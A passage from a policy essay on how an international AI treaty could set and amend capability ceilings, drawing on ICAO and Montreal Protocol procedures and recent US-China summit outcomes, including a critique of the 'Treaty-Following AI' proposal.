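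The same freedom would be dangerous if a test result triggered a ceiling. METR notes that a model's measured time horizon can shift by more than 25% depending on how evaluators time the humans who set the baseline. A state allowed to choose its own timing rule could bring a model below the threshold without changing it. ICAO does not let states depart from its rules over the high seas, and an AI treaty would need to be equally strict about tests that decide whether a limit applies.

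Allowing equivalent measures makes more sense for safeguards than for the ceiling. Two laboratories might protect a model's weights from theft in different ways and both succeed, and a panel could test their protections by trying to break in.

For the ceiling, the South Pacific rule would be too slow to correct a mistake, and letting states file differences would defeat the purpose. The best option seems to be steps agreed in advance, with a short emergency limit for surprises and votes to change the numbers within a range that parliaments have approved. This combination does not remove any of the objections, but it relies on majority votes only where there is a known limit to what a dissenting state could lose.

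### Does any of this matter before Washington and Beijing agree?

There is a good argument that the choice of procedure doesn't matter. The United States and China host nearly all the frontier developers, so no voting rule will produce a ceiling if they don't want one, and if they do, they can write whatever rule they like. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Wagman similarly holds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. On this view, adjustments and tacit acceptance are details of an agreement that nobody has offered to sign.

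The year's summits mostly support this. The September meeting in Washington produced the incident channel but no major breakthrough, according to CBS News, and Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models. Neither the incident channel nor an exchange of testing methods would set a ceiling on frontier AI.

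At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a wider agreement on minimum guardrails, and adds that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence but did not go into a definition. A ceiling on frontier AI would need such a definition. In the same week, the United States tightened its controls on chips for China.

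The objection is right about the ceiling but weaker for everything else. The two governments are already discussing testing methods and incident alerts, and these are the subjects on which ICAO's procedure would require a sovereignty-minded state to give up the least. Shared testing standards, with the right to file a difference, would need far less trust than a ceiling and would produce the measurements that a later ceiling would depend on.

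The two sides would also be bargaining partly over the procedure, so they couldn't leave it until afterwards. China fears being fixed in second place, and that depends on how the limit changes later. A ceiling that applies equally to both countries lets the one behind catch up, while a limit that each adjusts for itself does not. Washington fears that it would stop while China carried on in secret, and an agreed response to a failed inspection addresses that better than any numerical limit. The Montreal negotiators could start with a partial cut partly because they had a way to strengthen it. Without such a procedure, each side would have to fight for the final limit in the first treaty.

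New ways to make commitments credible might let the two governments agree to more. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that refuse any instruction that would break a named treaty, so that each government could rely more on the other's agents. The article mainly covers agents deployed by states, not private companies, so its proposal would help more with rules on the use of AI than with a limit on how capable a company's next model may be. It would also make votes to amend the treaty more consequential. If agents obeyed the treaty's current text, a majority that changed the text could immediately change how a government's own systems behaved, without its parliament's approval.

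A procedure written before the bargain might never be used, and the shipping carbon rules show that even a tested procedure can achieve little when a large state is determined to oppose it. But drafting one now would take little work. If a serious incident persuaded Washington and Beijing to act next spring, and their negotiators then spent a year deciding who could change the ceiling, AI horizons would grow about 10-fold before the rule existed.
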